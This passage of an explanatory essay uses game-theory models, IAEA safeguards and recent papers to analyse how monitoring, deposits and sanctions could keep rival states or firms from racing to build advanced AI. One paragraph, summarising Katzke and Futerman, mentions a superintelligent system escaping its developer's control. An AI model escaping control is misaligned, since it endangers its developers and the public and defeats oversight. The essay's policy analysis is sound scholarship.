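# Third-party enforcement of arms-race agreements: monitoring, sanctions and the institutions that carry them out

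## Why rivals who want restraint still race, and what a third party can do

In an arms race, rivals keep adding to their weapons, or to a technology with military uses, largely because each fears what the others are adding. Governments have tried to stop arms races with treaties that limit warships, missiles or nuclear tests. Some of these agreements are self-enforcing, meaning the parties comply only because the other parties' reactions to a violation would make it unprofitable. Third-party enforcement brings in someone outside the rivalry (a person, another state or a standing body) to observe the rivals, judge their conduct or punish them.

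Artificial intelligence has made this subject current again. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made by AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Both leaders may mean what they promised, but neither country can easily verify the other's sincerity, so each has to plan for the case in which the other does not mean it.

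### The race as a game

Game theorists simplify a race to two players who each choose between restraint and racing. Each player has four possible payoffs. T is the payoff from an unanswered breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance past the agreed limit that the rival does not match. C is the payoff when both restrain, R when both race, and S when the player restrains but its rival races. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > C > R > S.

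The example payoffs in this table come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development. Each cell gives the payoff to the player choosing the row, with the rival's in brackets.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | C = 2.5 (2.5) | S = 0.6 (3.2) |
| **Race** | T = 3.2 (0.6) | R = 1.0 (1.0) |

If the rival shows restraint (left column), restraint yields 2.5 and racing yields 3.2, so racing is better by 0.7. If the rival races (right column), restraint yields 0.6 and racing yields 1.0, so racing is better by 0.4. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1.0 each, although both could have had 2.5 if they had shown restraint.

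Mutual racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A player who stopped racing while the other continued would see its payoff fall from 1.0 to 0.6. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by racing while the other held back.

Gan assumes that a country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and that it expects half of that control if the two sides stay level. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and advancing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Mutual racing is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0, and being left behind is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 =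 0.6.

These values are illustrative, not estimates, and Gan notes that no evidence guides the figures for survival and control. If the other inputs stay fixed and control is worth less than 2, restraint gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so the temptation to break out disappears. The full prisoner's dilemma arises only if control is worth more than about 2.7 times survival. A good part of the disagreement over whether a real contest is a prisoner's dilemma is therefore about how much its leaders value winning.

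Officials have reasoned this way without game theory. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built (T), it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built (S), Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built (R), Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before, but this was still much better than letting Russia build alone. The memorandum therefore favored the railway. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side might build (C).

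### Why a promise does not help

Suppose the two players sign a treaty that commits both to restraint. The treaty doesn't change their payoffs, so racing still yields 3.2, against 2.5 for restraint. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that all parties prefer to no deal fails because each would gain by breaking it later and the others know it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives commitment problems as one of the main reasons rational states can end up at war when both would prefer some peaceful bargain. Time makes the problem worse because, as Jervis observes, even leaders who sincerely accept the status quo cannot bind their successors to it.

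Two other obstacles can look much the same from outside, and an enforcer does less about them.

One reason is ignorance of what the rival is doing or intends. The analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) put distrust at the center of the AI race. Distrust can cause a race even when neither side is tempted to cheat. If the temptation payoff T in the example falls from 3.2 to 2.0 and nothing else changes, neither player wants to cheat a partner who restrains, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But a player who puts the chance of the rival's restraint below about 44% still does better by racing, for fear of restraining alone and getting 0.6. Jervis describes this situation with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who all prefer to share a stag may each run after a rabbit because they doubt the others. Reassurance could be enough in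 that case, but not with T at 3.2, because a government that knew for certain that its rival was restraining would still gain 0.7 by breaking out. Ignorance also affects the negotiations, since states know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not, and Fearon notes that they can have reasons to misrepresent them to get a better deal.

The other obstacle is disagreement over how to divide the gains. Suppose one possible treaty is worth 2.9 to the leader and 2.1 to the follower, and another reverses the figures. Either treaty is better for both sides than mutual racing, which is worth 1.0 to each, but the talks may stall over which to sign. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that almost every attempt at cooperation between states involves this bargaining problem first and then an enforcement problem. The division also matters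 after the treaty is signed. If a breakout is still worth 3.2, the side that settled for 2.1 would gain 1.1 by breaking out, compared with 0.7 under an even split.

Problems of division and commitment are not entirely separate. Some disputes seem to concern things that no one can divide, such as who sits on a throne. Fearon doubts that many issues are like this, because states can usually add side-payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisible issues are really commitment problems. Drawing lots does create a commitment problem, since the loser has to honor the result.

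Inside a country, contracts deal with much of this. Two companies that fear each other's cheating can sign one, and a court can order the cheat to pay, with the state's power to seize property behind the order. A treaty has no state above it. Fearon makes the comparison with violence: a central government can threaten reprisals against people who use force within its borders, but no agency can credibly do this to states. ("Credible", said of a promise or threat, means that its maker will have reason to carry it out when the time comes.)

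Rivals who expect to meet again can partly make up for the lack of a court by threatening to resume the race if the other side cheats. The strength of that threat depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values a payoff one period later compared with the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2.5 next period is worth 2.25 now. A high δ makes an agreement easier to keep, but in Fearon's 1998 model it can also make one harder to reach, because each side has more reason to hold out for better terms when the terms will last. An outside enforcer who made terms last would presumably also make agreement somewhat harder to reach.

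### Four jobs for an outside body

A third party can inform, judge, punish, or hold rewards and deposits. One institution may do all four or only one. According to Jervis, cooperation becomes more likely when C or S rises, when T or R falls, or when each side grows more confident that the other will cooperate. The table below uses these conditions to show what each function can do in the running example. The amount of 0.8 is an arbitrary choice slightly above the temptation of 0.7, and the figures assume that the third party catches every breach and makes no mistakes.

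| What the outside body does | T | C | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Reports a breakout in time for the other side to resume racing | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fines anyone who races 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Takes a deposit of 0.8 from each side and gives a racer's deposit to the other | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Pays 0.8 to anyone who restrains | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

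**Informing** works by letting the victim respond. In Gan's model, a government that learns of a breakout in time can restart its own program. Both sides then get R, the payoff of a contested race, instead of T for the cheat and S for the victim. A late report leaves T and S in place. Timely information removes the reason to cheat a partner who restrains, but it gives a government no positive reason to restrain when its rival races. The government's payoff is then 1.0 either way, even with perfect detection, so two governments that expect the worst of each other can go on racing.

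The change to S may matter as much as the change to T. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other state does instead of acting on the first sign of threat. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about S. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to absorb a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe nearly certain.

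**Judging** determines which cell of the payoff matrix the parties are in, and so whether a penalty is due. It doesn't change any payoff directly, but a wrong verdict against a party that complied subtracts the penalty from C, which makes restraint less attractive. A judge is needed whenever the facts are in dispute. *Smart treaties* (Lehmann, 2025) considers two nations with a pact that requires an aggressor to compensate its victim. If one claims an attack and the other denies it, neither can be the judge.

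**Punishing** racers lowers T and, if the fine falls on everyone who races, R as well. In the example, any fine above 0.7 that is certain to be imposed makes restraint the better choice in both columns. If the fine deters everyone from racing, nobody has to pay it. But fines are hard to collect. Lehmann argues that, under ordinary treaties, no one can impose the penalty without overriding the sovereignty of the state that owes it.

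**Holding deposits** is a way around that, because the money is already in someone else's hands when the breach occurs. A forfeited deposit acts as a fine if the holder keeps it. If the holder passes it to the victim, S rises too. When both sides race, the two payments cancel and R stays at 1.0. Druzin (2016) proposes a standing system in which governments that join an agreement pay a deposit to an international body and forfeit it if they break their commitments. Druzin considers the penalty less important than the signal, since a government that puts money down gives others a reason to believe it. The idea has some laboratory support. In Cherry and McEvoy (2013), participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a refundable deposit before choosing how much to contribute to a common good. Cooperation came close to the best possible result when agreements required everyone to take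 part.

States have used such accounts to settle disputes, but not to restrain an arms race. Lehmann cites Iran's deposit under the Algiers Accords of 1981, worth about $3.95 billion in 2024 dollars, and Libya's deposit of about $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank in 2003, made to lift sanctions over the Pan Am 103 bombing. It is doubtful that a deposit of that size would deter a great power from a breakout it thought decisive. The deposit has to exceed T − C, and for a technology that might confer lasting strategic control, this could be more than any government would hand over.

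Rewards raise C and S. Unlike fines, they cost the most when everyone complies, and if the rivals fund them in equal shares, the arrangement is equivalent to a deposit. A guarantee can be cheaper because it pays out only if things go wrong. Jervis discusses a proposed "safety net" for white Rhodesians that promised fair payment for the property of anyone who left. Many were willing to stay if most others stayed, but nobody wanted to be among the last to leave. The promise would have made staying more likely by reducing the cost of leaving late.

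### What "neutral" can mean

Rivals will give these jobs only to someone they regard as neutral, and people use that word for at least three different things.

A third party may have no stake in the outcome, as when a country holds an escrow account for two others and does not care which of them gets the money. Such a party also has little to gain from doing the job well, so an enforcer's own incentives need separate attention.

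A third party can also be neutral in the sense that the rivals control it equally. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how future AI systems might make binding promises to one another, gives an example. Several systems of similar ability jointly build a more capable arbitrator, so each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it. The arbitrator would probably have no other goals, so it would also have no stake in the outcome. Its main task is to verify commitments rather than punish violations, partly because parties with unusual views about rules may find a verifier easier to accept. But a body in which each rival holds a veto has little independence, which *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal 1998) identifies, along with centralization, as a key property of such organizations. Each rival can use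 its veto to stop the body from favoring the other side, but also to block findings against itself.

The remaining meaning is that a fixed procedure binds the third party and leaves it no discretion. Some scholars have hoped to do without a trusted person by writing treaties as "smart contracts", programs on a blockchain (a shared transaction record maintained by a network of computers) that transfer money automatically when certain conditions hold. Lehmann compares such a program to a ticket machine, which can pay out only money that is already inside it. The program also cannot detect an invasion by itself, so it needs an outside source of information. If sensors provide it, a faulty one could trigger a payment, and whoever runs the sensors becomes the trusted third party. A betting market could provide it instead, but one that settles on its own price is open to manipulation. The procedure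 is also not always fixed. In 2016, after a thief exploited a programming error to take cryptocurrency worth $50 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, the people running the network agreed to rewrite its history and undo the theft.

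## How far rivals can restrain each other without an enforcer

Rivals can carry out a threat to resume racing without an outsider. Axelrod (1981), in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, asked when self-interested players cooperate without a central authority, and modelled the question as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the same players. The running example shows how much repetition can achieve and the assumptions this depends on.

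### The threat to resume the race

Suppose that in each period the two players choose between restraint and racing, and at the end of the period each sees what the other did. Both restrain as long as neither has raced, and both race forever once either has. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

A player who keeps to the rule gets C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total, because 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A player who breaks out gets T once and R in every later period, which is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

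C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

In the example this is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32, so a player who values a payoff next period at a third of the same payoff now is patient enough. The threat is also credible, because a player who expects the other to race does better by racing too (1.0 against 0.6).

Racing forever, however, hurts the victim as much as the cheat. Each loses 1.5 per period, so after a breach both would gain by forgiving it and starting again, and a cheat who expects forgiveness has little to fear. Shorter punishments reduce this problem but require a somewhat higher δ. A single period of racing deters a breakout if 1.5δ is at least 0.7, which requires a δ of at least 0.47. Two periods require about 0.35.

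Now suppose that a breakout stays hidden for k periods. The cheat collects T for k periods and R from then on, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

| Periods before the rival reacts (k) | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.91 |
| 24 | 0.95 |

The punishment must also last longer the longer cheating goes undetected. If a breakout stays hidden for 12 periods, even almost perfectly patient players need at least six periods of racing to cancel the cheat's gain.

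These thresholds are less demanding in calendar time than they look. If a period is a month, a δ of 0.91 per month is the same as 0.32 per year, and most governments are surely more patient than that. By this arithmetic, a government that discounts the future by 5% a year could tolerate a lag of about 22 years. That is absurd for most arms races, because it assumes that a cheat with a 22-year head start falls back to a level race as soon as its rival finds out. Real head starts persist, and some may be decisive. Restraint then depends on the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and the point after which an answer comes too late. If the lag exceeds the window, the cheat keeps T for good, and no amount of patience makes restraint the better choice.

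δ also has to reflect the chance that there will be a next period. If the contest has an even chance of ending each year for unrelated reasons, the patient government's δ falls from 0.95 to about 0.48, and the longest tolerable lag falls from 22 years to about a year and a half. A known end is worse. Neither side has anything to lose in the last period, so both race; that leaves nothing to lose in the period before, and the reasoning runs back to the start. A race that ends when somebody reaches a technological finish line resembles this, although uncertainty about the date makes it less severe.

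The threat to resume racing must also stay credible as the technology advances. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a leader and a laggard who both accumulate knowledge. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race, it has no reason to keep paying once it is too far ahead to be caught, so a laggard who foresees this refuses the deal. A single payment in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology can work because it keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race if the leader stops sharing. This resembles the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states give up the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. A technology-sharing deal can survive imperfect monitoring, but when the prize for winning is large, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too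 large nor too small.

### When neither side wants to cheat

All of this assumes that rivals value an unanswered breakout more than mutual restraint. If they value it less, the race is a stag hunt, and reliable information about each other may be enough to sustain restraint without any threat.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost every cognitive task) is of this kind, and they call it a trust dilemma. They accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that these also make racing a bad idea. The assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and rational and care above all about survival. But a rival that sees a decisive advantage coming has reason to attack the project or steal its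 results. A system that could defeat any army would also endanger its own developer if it escaped control, and the sudden leap in capability needed for such an advantage would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even a system that stayed under control would give a handful of people power over everyone else in the winning country. A government sure of its rival's restraint would therefore not want to build superintelligence.

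In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than one in nine. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a stake as large as survival, but they also think a treaty would hardly need enforcing, since fear of the conflict that a race would cause might be enough to keep both sides from racing.

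The one-in-nine threshold depends heavily on the choice of 10, and another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In that example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally ruinous, so it builds. With these numbers, the United States would need to be 90% confident that China wouldn't build one before it held back.

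Gan's payoff formulas give a rough estimate of how dangerous racing must be for the game to be a stag hunt. The estimate uses the values from the running example, except that the chance of catastrophe is now the same whether one country races or both do.

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Kind of game | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 34% | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
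| 40% | Stag hunt | 67% |
| 50% | Stag hunt | 33% |
| 60% | Stag hunt | 13% |
| Above 70% | Restraint is better whatever the rival does | None |

A threshold of one in nine corresponds to a catastrophe risk of about 61%. So if leaders value control as highly as Gan's example supposes, Katzke and Futerman's optimism about verification is justified only if those leaders believe a race would more likely than not end in disaster. Leaders who care little about dominance would need less persuading, and Katzke and Futerman rely heavily on the assumption that states mainly seek survival. That assumption fits some advocates of racing poorly. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on using AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

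Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, leave open which kind of game rival states are playing. In their model, a state that races moves faster than one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that hits both. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas imply that both race if the loss from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. If the outcome of the research is twice as uncertain, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

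Unequal rivals may have different incentives to pause. Suppose a frontrunner would win with a probability of 88% if both states chose the same policy. The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does once the loss exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until the loss exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard exploits its restraint. Better information does not help the frontrunner here, because it would show that the laggard is racing.

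Greater danger doesn't always lead rivals to show more restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a larger potential loss makes a moratorium easier to sustain, while *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that higher risk widens the range of conditions in which rational actors deploy a technology at an expected loss. In the second paper's model, a catastrophe would strike everyone, but the winner gets nearly all of the prize. A government that expects its rival to go ahead regardless gains little safety by holding back, so the danger does little to deter it.

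### Knowing a rival's strength

Information about a rival's strength can have quite different effects from information about its compliance. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) made this point with an early formal model of the AI race. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and that team's level of safety is the probability that this goes well. "Enmity" measures how bad a rival's success would be, up to the point where it is as bad as a disaster.

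In a model race between two teams with maximal enmity, each team's capability can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and full safety sets a team back by 1 on the same scale. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%, because weak teams cut corners to compensate. If each knows both, the risk is 42%. The leader can then be only as safe as its lead allows, so it takes very few precautions when it sees a rival close behind.

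*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later showed that this result depends on assuming the highest score always wins. In the paper's model, a small lead raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Public knowledge of capabilities has two opposite effects: states that discover they are close cut back on safety, and states that discover they are far apart compete less. The second effect is stronger unless small leads are highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. The paper's historical example is the Manhattan Project, which went ahead partly because the United States didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

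In these models, each side chooses its level of safety only once. Neither can promise to respond to what the other does, so the models cannot show whether a threat would sustain restraint. But they do give an outside body a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Reporting that both sides are within an agreed limit reassures them, but reporting that they are three weeks apart could make both less careful in a race where three weeks decides the outcome.

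### Pacing against a shared danger

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make what is probably the most developed case for restraint without an enforcer. They ask when two profit-maximizing firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention, and think the answer might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends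 on how far the leading firm is above the threshold and never falls as that distance grows. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level race to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until the threshold catches up. If they are very far above it, they keep racing because the wait would be too long to be worthwhile. When one firm is ahead, the follower runs at full speed until it draws level, and the leader picks the best moment to stop and wait.

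Two cutoffs for the hazard determine which pattern can be an equilibrium. When both firms race instead of pacing, their speed is higher by 1 − g. This adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of each firm's profit, since each also suffers from the other's progress. If the hazard is lower than that, racing is worth more than pacing to both firms. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down with it. If the hazard is higher than even this, a leader gains by slowing down for a while against a rival that never will, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. (When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.)

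In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Per unit of initial profit, pacing forever is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing forever 0.345. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races gets only 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, slightly less than the 0.345 it gets by racing at once. Both firms would therefore be better off if they both paced, but neither can bring that about alone.

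When the risk of disaster is below the lower cutoff, the firms have no commitment problem, because each earns more when both race than when both pace, even allowing for the disaster. Neither firm can use threats to make the other pace forever, since either can secure the racing payoff whatever its rival does. But the model counts only the profits that the firms would lose. If a disaster also harms the public, the risk may be far too high for everyone else while it is still too low for the firms to restrain each other. An enforcer would then have to impose restraint on firms that don't want it, which is harder than helping them keep a promise.

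Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing then has a smaller speed advantage over pacing.

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. But AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L during which a new capability is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly abandons pacing builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can notice. The rival can then race too, but both firms now move at the same speed, so the cheating firm keeps its lead until a disaster occurs. The table applies their formula to the same example, with a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is constant above the threshold. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

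| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

The time units are illustrative and don't translate into months. When the danger is only just high enough for the firms to prefer pacing, a very short period of secrecy is enough to make them abandon it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as the research organization METR. In their model, self-restraint works best when an outsider supplies this information.

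### Getting both sides to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop development permanently. It starts from a January 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." In the model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they never go past a certain level of danger, because a firm that stops there knows that the other will see it and then prefer to stop too.

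If news of a stop instead arrives after a random delay, the firm that stopped falls behind in the meantime, while the danger from its rival's work continues. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news removes that equilibrium but creates a new temptation to wait and stop only after confirming that the other firm has stopped.

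The outcome also depends on trust, since each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. In a version of the model where both would stop at once if they could coordinate, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. Intermediate trust allows both immediate stopping and endless racing, and with high trust two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. When trust is intermediate, moderately better transparency can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because each firm then loses little by waiting to confirm that the other has stopped. Only still faster detection restores it. A monitoring scheme that is better than nothing but still slow could therefore make a pause less stable, at least if the pause depends on each side stopping before it has proof that the other has.

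Countries are also less reliably patient than a national discount factor implies, because governments are not single players. Roussel and colleagues note that the party in power in the United States is also competing to keep the presidency every four years, and may make short-term decisions that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

Most of these models also assume that both sides agree on how dangerous the technology is. In the example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, suppose that one firm puts the hazard at 0.4 and the other at 0.9. The first prefers racing even to mutual restraint. The second would like to pace, but its best reply to a rival that always races is to race. To stop racing, they would need evidence about the danger itself, because the race would go on even if each could observe the other perfectly.

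Where restraint is possible, racing usually remains possible too. Racing is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at any discount factor δ, of every stag hunt, and of Fudenberg and Koh's model between the two cutoffs. Gan finds the same even after adding paid monitoring to the game. These models show that rivals could settle on restraint, but not that they will. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, attribute much of the cooperation and discord in world politics to how far the parties' interests overlap, how much the future matters to them and how many of them there are. But they also call perceptions "always significant and often decisive", and argue that the success of reciprocity depends partly on the institutions within which states negotiate. An inspectorate (a standing body that checks compliance and reports on it) could help rivals settle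 on restraint without any power to punish, if its reports gave both governments the same grounds for expecting it.

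## How monitoring deters a secret advance

An inspectorate can deter cheating even if it has no power to punish, because a government expects to gain less from a breakout if it thinks its rival will find out in time to respond.

### From declarations to a timely finding

Monitoring means gathering evidence about what the parties to an agreement do, and verification means judging from that evidence whether they are keeping it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the most elaborate international system, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A state first declares its material and facilities. Inspectors compare these declarations with plant records and their own measurements, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. If they find a discrepancy, they investigate before drawing a conclusion.

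A state that wants to cheat can interfere with the evidence. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists methods such as falsifying records, replacing fuel assemblies with dummies and borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are visiting. Inspectors can counter borrowing by visiting several plants at once.

Detection also has to come early enough. The IAEA estimates a "conversion time" for each material, the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. This is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA cautiously assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the other parts of the weapon. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection should take about as long as conversion under these assumptions, so inspectors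 have to check plutonium metal far more often than low-enriched uranium.

Detection within that time is not enough if the other side needs months to respond. Gan cites a 1989 American paper on verifying START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The paper distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

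### How likely detection has to be

Let p be the detection probability, the chance that a breakout is discovered within the response window. A government that complies gets C. If it breaks out, it gets R when the rival finds out in time and resumes racing, and T otherwise. Compliance is at least as good if

C ≥ pR + (1 − p)T, which rearranges to p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

In the running example, the required chance is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. It is low because a breakout gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. The same ratio gave the lowest discount factor that sustains restraint in the repeated game, although the cheat's fall back to R was certain but delayed in that game and happens only with probability p here.

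The more a government values strategic control, the higher the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating. In Gan's payoff formulas, this threshold rises to 50% if control is worth eight times as much as survival instead of four times, and to about 62% if it is worth 20 times as much. The threshold stays below 70% however much a government values control, because a government caught cheating loses half of the control it hoped to win.

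That limit assumes that a timely finding puts the rivals back on level terms. If the cheat keeps part of its head start, it loses less by being caught. Suppose a caught cheat gets 2.0 instead of 1.0. The threshold is then 58%, and if it gets 2.5 or more, even certain detection does not deter it. A penalty on top of the resumed race would strengthen deterrence.

Monitoring has to meet the threshold on the cheat's best route, not just on average. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a regime's overall detection probability is roughly that of its weakest part, since a rational cheat goes where it is least likely to be caught. A regime that catches 90% of violations in declared data centers and 10% of those at secret sites therefore has a detection probability of about 10%. This is one reason why *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogs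 28 possible verification mechanisms, puts those for covert projects in a separate group. But hidden routes can be slower or more expensive. If hiding a project lowers the payoff of an unanswered breakout from 3.2 to 2.8, a 17% chance of detection is enough to deter it.

Deterrence is a weaker standard than prevention. At the 32% threshold, a government that attempts a breakout still succeeds 68% of the time. Monitoring at this level protects the other side only if the potential cheat has roughly the assumed payoffs, knows the odds and acts on them. It may not deter leaders who overrate their ability to hide a project. An inspectorate also can't easily tell how much it deters. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and expects only that it rises with the ability to detect.

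### What both sides will pay for

Gan models whether two countries would agree to pay for enough monitoring. The country that leads in AI proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country pays for monitoring up front and then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. When only one advances, a public finding may expose it, and the other can then restart its own program.

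Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance that none arrives in a response window of w months is exp(−mw), so the detection probability is

p = 1 − exp(−mw).

Putting this into the deterrence condition gives the lowest rate of findings that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

The logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The window is the time the follower would need to catch up with a paused leader, which is 12 months at the start. (The follower is only six months behind, but 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas reaching it, and that source runs out as the gap closes.) The minimum rate is therefore 0.383/12, or 0.0319 findings a month. At this rate, an inspectorate would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout, but it would have the required 32% chance of discovering one within the 12-month window.

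Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from a mutual pause. That gain is C − R, or 1.5, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring to each country at 27m, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement can both deter cheating and be acceptable to the two countries only if the minimum rate is no higher than this maximum. At the start, the minimum is lower. Each country pays 0.86 for monitoring and is left with 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

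The same budget does little to prevent a breakout. Reducing a breakout's chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from the pause. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start would still succeed about 51% of the time. Governments that insist on near-certain detection would therefore need much cheaper monitoring or a much larger gain from the pause.

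Gan's monitoring cost covers only the resources used, not the secrets that inspectors might expose. At the start, each country is 0.64 better off under the agreement than in a race, so a country that values the secrets it would lose at more than 0.64 would refuse the agreement.

### Why growing compute ends the agreement

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding computing power, or compute, which doubles every six months in the example. A follower that breaks out late starts with the same AI as one that breaks out early but has more chips, so it catches up faster. The table shows Gan's results for a planned 36-month pause.

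| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
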